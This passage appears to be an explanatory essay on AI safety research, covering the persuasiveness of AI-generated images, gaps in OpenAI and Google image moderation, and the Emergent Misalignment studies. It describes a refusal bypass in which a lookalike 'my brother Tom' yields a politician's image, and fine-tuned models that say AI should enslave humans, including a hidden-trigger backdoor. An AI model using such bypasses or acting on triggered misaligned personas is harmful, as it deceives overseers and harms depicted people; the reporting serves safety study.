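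The fieldwork dates from autumn 2020, and video generators have improved a great deal since. But newer experiments with AI-made material haven't found a large advantage for pictures either. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans false news articles on two subjects, with text alone, AI-generated stills, or real footage taken out of context. The format made no difference to the credibility of a story about the missing airliner MH370. For a story about an invented peace deal between Russia and Ukraine, the misused footage was more credible than text, but AI-generated images rarely were. Fact-checks worked about equally well against all three formats.

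In that experiment, the only visual method that clearly beat text was putting a false caption on a real video. Real footage needs no generator, so a ban on generating pictures of politicians would leave propagandists free to use this method.

*Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with three written versions of a foreign-policy scenario. The video moved people's opinions about as much as a long text did, and marginally less than a long text with AI-generated pictures. All three moved opinions more than a short text did. The experiment measured reactions to a scenario rather than deception, but it suggests that studies may overstate video's effect if they compare it with a brief written summary.

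*Assessing the Persuasive Effect of AI-Generated Image Support of Arguments* (Quadras, Stede and Wachsmuth, 2026) found that generated images may make a written argument more persuasive, depending on the topic. *Data Visualization or Visual Exemplars?* (Sun, Shen and colleagues) tested corrections of false health claims on 1,751 people. Corrections illustrated with a generated picture of an example had a small advantage over text alone, but those with infographics didn't.

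OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rates the model's persuasion risk as marginally "medium" for text and "low" for voice. The model's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, though they did better in three of twelve comparisons. Its audio clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of talking to a person. These figures don't establish that text was more persuasive than speech, because OpenAI compared each with a different human baseline.

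Together, the experiments give little reason to treat political lies in pictures as far more dangerous than the same lies in writing. These findings don't apply to sexual deepfakes, which can humiliate someone without persuading anyone.

### What moderation covers

The rules are sometimes laxer for images than for text. When OpenAI's moderation model for developers began to accept images in 2024, it still checked some categories, including hate and harassment, only in text. Similarly, the 2024 text version of Google's ShieldGemma classifiers covers hate speech and harassment, but the 2025 image version covers only sexual, violent and dangerous content.

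Both companies left hate and harassment out of their image classifiers, perhaps because these categories depend heavily on context. A developer who relied on either tool alone could filter racist abuse in text but not racist cartoons. OpenAI's own image generator has additional checks, so this gap mainly affects developers who build products with the free tools.

*Beyond Release* (2025) finds that many voice-cloning services forbid users to copy someone's voice without consent, but most don't ask for proof of consent.

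Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests is a more promising shared safeguard, since the same model may receive the request whether the user wants text or a picture. The evidence is mixed, however. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o's image generator, the chatbot's refusals prevented some violations but also blocked many acceptable requests. These tests measured how much refusals add, but didn't compare their reliability for pictures and text. A direct test would make the same harmful requests for both written answers and images, and compare how often the model complied.

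One reason to expect gaps between text and image safeguards is that teaching a model to refuse certain names works better for text. Alt and colleagues describe a user who asks for a picture of the health secretary smoking and is refused. The user then asks for a picture of "my brother Tom", who looks exactly like the health secretary, and gets it. Changing the name to Tom in a written story would remove most of the harm, but the picture still shows the politician's face.

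Refusal training on text alone also doesn't cover requests that are harmful only when the words are combined with an uploaded picture. This problem led OpenAI to check the two together in Images 2.5.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

Training a model on one kind of output can also cause problems in another. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that teaching a model to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

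In one study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. This is probably a fairer estimate, because the researchers selected the eight questions partly for being interesting.

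In control experiments, models trained on secure code almost never gave such answers. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore wasn't enough, and the effect seems to have depended on the assistant giving it to someone who hadn't asked for it and didn't know it was insecure.

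The researchers also compared the model with one they had trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model still refused most direct requests for harmful help, so it hadn't simply lost its safety training. In another experiment, they trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. It then gave harmful answers to other questions only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could have missed the problem.

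Later work suggests that the effect doesn't require code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on text containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Some of their models gave harmful answers up to 40% of the time.

OpenAI researchers proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with morally dubious characters in its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code strengthened this pattern. When the researchers strengthened it artificially, the model gave more harmful answers, and when they suppressed it, the model gave fewer. On this account, the model learns what sort of character would write insecure code, then responds as that character in conversation.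 Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the effect.

Fine-tuning on insecure code is a poor method for someone who wants a harmful chatbot, because training directly on harmful answers would be simpler. The effect matters more to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own programs without checking them for flaws. It would probably be weaker there, because real programs contain far fewer flaws than the researchers' examples, in which every answer was insecure. But a company that tested only the model's code would miss the effect, since a code scanner can't detect bad advice about an unhappy marriage, for example.
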